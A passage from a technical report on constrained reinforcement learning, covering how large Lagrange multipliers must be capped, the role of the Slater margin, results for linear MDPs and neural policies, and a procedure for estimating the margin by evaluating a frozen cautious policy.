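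This learner always plays a best response, so with one constraint the short argument at the start of this section would be enough. With several constraints, a best response to high multipliers may still violate one of them. In the earlier example, action X violates one constraint by 0.1 and leaves slack of 0.3 on the other. If both multipliers are 10, the constraint terms add a net 2 to X's score, and the learner may play X even though this raises one multiplier further. Chiefari and colleagues use the weak adaptivity of gradient descent to show that slack on one constraint cannot offset a violation of another indefinitely. With high probability, the size of the multipliers stays below a threshold proportional to 1/ρ.

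With stochastic inputs, the algorithm has regret of order √T, satisfies every budget exactly and violates the other constraints by order √T. With adversarial inputs, it earns a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best possible reward. In both cases the benchmark may choose a different action in every round, which makes it more demanding than the best fixed policy. These guarantees do not carry over directly to CMDPs, where the learner commits to a policy before seeing the costs and its actions affect later states.

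### Results without Slater's condition

All the self-bounding results require ρ to be positive, since their bounds on λ become infinite as ρ goes to zero. In online convex optimisation, another kind of method does not rely on the margin and instead lets the penalty weight grow very large. In this setting, the learner picks a point from a convex set in each round and then sees a convex loss function and a convex constraint function.

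In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024), Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze set the weight from the positive violation so far, V, which never decreases. A simple version uses the weight βe^(βV) and gives the learner the loss plus the weighted positive part of the excess. Suppose the learner's regret on this combined loss is at most c√T times 1 plus the largest weight. The benchmark must satisfy the constraint in every round, so it never incurs a penalty. The learner's penalties add up to at least e^(βV) − 1, and therefore

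regret + e^(βV) − 1 ≤ c√T · (1 + βe^(βV)).

With β = 1/(2c√T), the last term on the right is half of e^(βV), and moving it to the left gives

regret + e^(βV)/2 ≤ c√T + 1.

So regret is at most c√T + 1. Regret also cannot be below −T when losses lie in [0, 1], so V is at most of order √T · ln T. With c = 1 and a million rounds, the bound on positive violation is about 29,000. The penalty weight may reach about 1,000 in such a run, far above any cap in this report, but the exponential term on the left more than offsets its effect on regret.

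Occupancy measures form a convex set, so this method also applies to CMDPs with known transitions and full feedback. When transitions are unknown, the learner does not know which occupancy measures are possible, so the simple argument no longer applies. The 2025 algorithm of Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues handles unknown transitions without needing a positive margin, as long as the constraints are stochastic.

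## Estimating the margin with function approximation and neural policies

The procedures so far keep separate statistics for every state and action. Large problems have too many states for this, so learners represent states and actions with features or a neural network and fit a limited number of parameters. Such a learner can still get a valid lower bound on the margin ρ by running a cautious policy and measuring its costs, but it usually can't determine how far this bound is below ρ.

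### What carries over from tables

In the tabular setting, MA-OPS relies on an exact solution for the policy with the most slack and on confidence bounds for all costs and transition probabilities. CV-OPS and the fixed estimation phase need a policy player with a proven regret bound.

Weaker versions of all three exist for linear MDPs, where every transition probability and expected cost is a weighted sum of h known features of the state and action. The learner estimates costs and future values by least squares, with an error that depends on h rather than the number of states. It plans with optimistic value estimates because it can't solve a linear program over all states.

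None of the three is usable with neural networks, but the learner can still evaluate a fixed policy. If it freezes a network and runs it for fresh episodes, the average cost satisfies the same Hoeffding bound as for any other policy, however the learner trained the network.

### Lower bounds are easy and upper bounds are hard

Any policy's slack is at most ρ, so a reliable measurement of one policy's cost gives a valid lower bound on ρ. Suppose training in the two-action example goes badly and produces a network that plays A one time in five. Its slack is 0.02, while ρ = 0.1. The radius 2/0.02 = 100 is then safe but five times as large as necessary.

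The learner also needs an upper estimate of ρ to determine when it can stop searching. It must show that no policy has a much lower constraint cost than the one it found, and failing to find such a policy does not prove that none exists. Even if the learner measures a slack of 0.02 precisely, it cannot tell whether the network is badly trained or the problem's margin really is 0.02.

If costs cannot be negative, no policy's slack exceeds the cost limit, so we know without any estimation that ρ is at most 0.3 in the example. A learner that has established a margin of 0.15 could stop there, but if ρ = 0.1, it will never establish a margin that large.

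In a linear MDP, optimistic cost estimates can in principle supply a better upper bound, as they do in the tabular search, but the published confidence widths are too large. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, ICLR 2026) subtracts a confidence width from each estimated cost. In the two-action example with one feature per action, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the width for an action is about 18,700 divided by the square root of the number of times the learner has played it. After a million plays it is still about 19, although no cost exceeds 1.

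The allowance is so large because it must hold for every policy the algorithm might produce. The algorithm mixes its policy with a uniformly random one about T^(1/4) times over T episodes, and each mixing makes the set of possible policies more complex. This adds a factor of T^(1/4) to the allowance.

### How results for linear MDPs treat the margin

The simplest approach is to assume that ρ is known, as *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) does for a learner with a fixed dataset. The algorithm caps the sum of the multipliers at 1 + 1/ρ, which is 11 in the two-action example. The extra 1 keeps the radius C at least 1 above λ*, so the violation is at most the combined error, by the earlier violation lemma.

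The amount of data needed grows as 1/ρ², so a learner that assumes half the true margin needs four times as much. Estimating the margin from the dataset would also be difficult, because the main result only requires the data to cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. The most cautious policy may visit others, and its cost would then be hard to estimate.

Yu and colleagues avoid the margin as an input. In their setting an adversary chooses the losses (which play the role of negative rewards) and reveals them in full after each episode, while costs are stochastic. An earlier method by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, for losses that do not change, clips the multiplier to 2L/ρ, where L is the number of steps per episode. Yu and colleagues replace this cap with a regularised update:

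λ ← max{0, (1 − c₁)λ + η · (estimated excess) − c₂}.

The two small constants pull λ towards zero, and neither depends on ρ. They are there for the part of the proof that deals with how λ drifts from one episode to the next. That drift depends partly on how much the policy has just changed. The learner cannot compute this effect without the transition probabilities, so the update subtracts an upper bound on it.

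With one-step episodes and T = 1,000,000, the regularisation shrinks λ by only about 0.4% over the whole run, which has the same effect as loosening the cost limit by 0.00013. This is still enough to prove that λ stays below order L²/ρ, up to logarithmic factors, and that regret and violation are of order T^(3/4).

The margin still appears in the bounds. The leading violation term is hL⁵T^(3/4)/ρ, which is about 632,000 for the two-action example before constants and logarithms. This is more than twice the violation of 300,000 that always playing A would cause.

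The published constants would also stop this algorithm from learning. It shrinks the features of any action whose cost it classifies as uncertain, and in a million-episode run it would shrink both actions' features almost to zero. Its estimates of loss and cost would then be close to zero, so λ would never rise and the learner would play A and B equally often throughout. The algorithm would need more than 10¹⁴ episodes to avoid this. The paper reports a job-scheduling simulation of 100,000 episodes, repeated ten times, in which violation rose quickly at first and then converged to zero, so the simulation presumably used smaller constants.

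Other results leave the margin inside constants that they do not state. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, analyse a learner that updates its policy, its value estimates and the multiplier after every single step. The analysis covers only tables, but deep reinforcement learning often uses the same structure. They clip each multiplier to 2/((1 − γ)ρ), with ρ given and γ the discount factor, and prove that the average error falls as K^(−1/6) after K steps. With ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the cap is 2,000. (Their Slater condition, as printed, leaves out the constraint limits. The cap is valid only if ρ is measured from those limits.)

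### A restricted policy class has its own margin

A neural network of fixed size cannot represent every policy, and may not be able to represent the most cautious one. The margin that matters for the cap is therefore the largest slack among the policies available to the learner. In the two-action example, suppose the learner always explores by choosing at random in 10% of episodes. It then plays A at least 5% of the time, so its largest possible slack is 0.08. Evaluating the trained policy with exploration on measures this smaller margin.

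Bai and colleagues define the margin δ within the policy class from the start. It sets both the cap of 2/δ and the policy's step size, which is proportional to 1/(1 + 2/δ). Setting δ to 0.02 instead of 0.1 makes the policy learn about five times more slowly.

Their bounds also contain an approximation error term that no choice of cap removes. If ε is the mean squared error with which the policy class can follow the ideal update, regret includes a term T√ε and violation includes a term Tδ√ε. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, the learner may lose 0.01 of reward per step and exceed the limit by 0.001 per step for as long as it runs. The factor of δ comes from the violation lemma, which divides the error √ε by C − λ*. Since C = 2/δ and λ* is at most 1/δ, this difference is at least 1/δ, so the result is at most δ√ε.

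The apparent advantage of a very high cap may be limited, because ε has to cover every multiplier up to the cap. Payoffs are larger at high multipliers, so the errors in following them probably are too.

A restricted class can also lack the mixtures that solve a constrained problem. Suppose a network can represent only "always A" and "always B". The margin is still 0.1 and the best multiplier is still 2.5. But the only feasible policy is "always B", which earns nothing, while the optimal mixture earns 0.25. The learner can recover the mixture by saving networks during training and drawing one at random for each episode. If it deploys only the last network, it may get either policy, even when the average cost during training was exactly at the limit.

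### What deep safe reinforcement learning does

Deep learning software often has no cap to set. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives the uncapped update of the previous section, although nobody has proved that a neural policy learner has small regret on every interval. OmniSafe combines this update with common algorithms such as PPO, TRPO and SAC. A particular version may offer an optional cap, which would appear in its configuration.

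The user has to choose the initial multiplier and its learning rate. According to OmniSafe's documentation, results are sensitive to both. High values can lead to low reward, and low values can lead to constraint violations.

One practical example is *EigenSafe* (2025), which uses a single multiplier updated by gradient steps. According to its implementation notes, the multiplier grew "sufficiently large" during training to enforce the constraints. This observation is specific to the tasks in that study and doesn't indicate how large the multiplier should be in another.

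*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared ways of updating the multiplier λ on eight safety tasks and found that performance was highly sensitive to its value.

Much of the other research tries to make the multiplier λ change more smoothly. The standard update responds only to the accumulated violation, so λ often overshoots. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) add terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change. They report better results on the Safety Gym benchmark and less sensitivity to the settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulated tasks. Both methods address how λ approaches its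 target, which is a separate question from how large it may need to be.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do set an explicit cap on the multiplier. They train a network to imitate a teacher, and when they deploy it, the multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. To choose the cap, they tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. The cap is the largest multiplier up to which the average final reward stayed above 75% of its level without a multiplier. From the same trials, they also picked the best fixed multiplier, the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce reward.

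| Environment | Cap | Best fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid with hidden obstacles) | 1 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 30 | 1 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 10 | 0.3 (no value fully met the rule) |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 10 | 0.3 |
| Ant (running) | 30 | 10 |

The cap ranges from 3 to about 33 times the best fixed value, so multiplying either one by a constant would not predict the other. The average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap.

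The cap also determines the step size in this method. If an episode exceeds its budget by a fifth of the environment's largest budget, λ rises by a fifth of the cap. A cap that is too high therefore makes λ increase too much, even if λ never reaches the cap.

This 75% rule protects reward but would not detect a cap too low to enforce the constraint. Kwon and colleagues report that the network had a lower average cost with the multiplier than without it in all five environments, and a lower final reward in four.

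None of these experiments estimates the Slater margin, and there appears to be no published experiment with neural policies that does.

### Estimating the margin by evaluation

The following procedure needs no theory of neural networks. It assumes stochastic costs, scaled so that an episode's total lies in [0, 1].

1. Train a policy to minimise cost, ignoring the reward. With several constraints, use the constraint-only game.
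2. Freeze the policy and run it for n fresh episodes.
3. For each of the m constraints, subtract the average cost from the limit, and let s be the smallest result.
4. Compute ρ̂ = s − √(ln(m/δ)/(2n)).
5. If ρ̂ is positive, set the radius to 2/ρ̂ and train the real policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, ρ̂ is at most the frozen policy's margin and therefore at most ρ. Step 1 may violate the constraints, so it is best done in a simulator if one is available. Step 2 has to use the real environment, because a margin measured in an inaccurate simulator may not hold there.

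In the two-action example, suppose that step 1 finds B. To certify half of the margin with δ = 0.05, the confidence width must be 0.05 when the average cost is exactly 0.2, so

n = ln(20)/(2 · 0.05²) ≈ 600 episodes.

The average is as likely to be above 0.2 as below it, so 600 episodes are enough only about half the time. A width of 0.025 allows for an unlucky sample and takes about 2,400 episodes. Both episode counts grow as 1/ρ².

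| Margin of the trained policy | Episodes with average luck | Episodes to succeed with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 0.03 | 6,700 | 26,600 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 240,000 |

By comparison, CV-OPS's stopping rule took about 38,000 episodes in this example, and Li and colleagues' rule for a known safe policy took about 8,200. Evaluation takes fewer episodes because n is fixed in advance, so the bound has to hold only once. The evaluation count excludes training, which may take far longer for a neural network.

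A user who wants to stop as soon as the estimate looks good should use Li and colleagues' rule instead. Choosing the best of several trained networks also invalidates the bound, because that network's estimate may be high by chance. The simplest remedy is to choose the network using one set of episodes and measure its margin on another.

Long episodes with a tight limit need a different confidence bound. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each step costs 0 or 1, and the limit is 25. After scaling, the margin is at most 0.025. Even if the frozen policy never incurs a cost, the formula above needs about 9,600 episodes to certify half of that margin. The empirical Bernstein bound, whose width shrinks when observed costs vary little, needs about 690. This bound does not help in the two-action example if costs are 0 or 1, because they vary too much.

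In a run of a million episodes, the floor gives a radius of 31.6, and the estimate improves on it only after about 1,100 evaluation episodes. With 600 evaluation episodes, ρ̂ is typically 0.05 and the radius is 40. With 2,400, the radius falls to about 27. In a run of 100 million episodes, even 600 evaluation episodes are clearly worthwhile.

If ρ̂ is zero or negative, the policy may be badly trained, the sample may be too small, or the constraints may be impossible to satisfy with any slack. The user can train longer and evaluate again on new episodes. If ρ̂ is still not positive, the user can use the floor instead or loosen the limit slightly.

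### When the multiplier stays at its cap

During the main run, the user should watch for a multiplier stuck at its cap while the average cost exceeds the limit. With a neural policy, this can mean that training has failed rather than that the cap is too low. The frozen cautious policy helps to tell the two apart.

Suppose there is one constraint and rewards lie in [0, 1]. If the cautious policy still has slack of at least ρ̂, it scores at least 2 on the Lagrangian at the cap, while any policy that exceeds the limit scores less than 1. A learner that exceeds the limit at the cap is therefore using a policy that scores much worse than the cautious network it has already saved. Raising the cap is unlikely to fix this, but restarting the policy from the cautious network might.

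The user should run the cautious policy again for a few hundred fresh episodes. If its slack has fallen below ρ̂, either the original estimate was one of the 5% that fail or the environment has changed. The user can then recompute ρ̂ or double the radius as described earlier.
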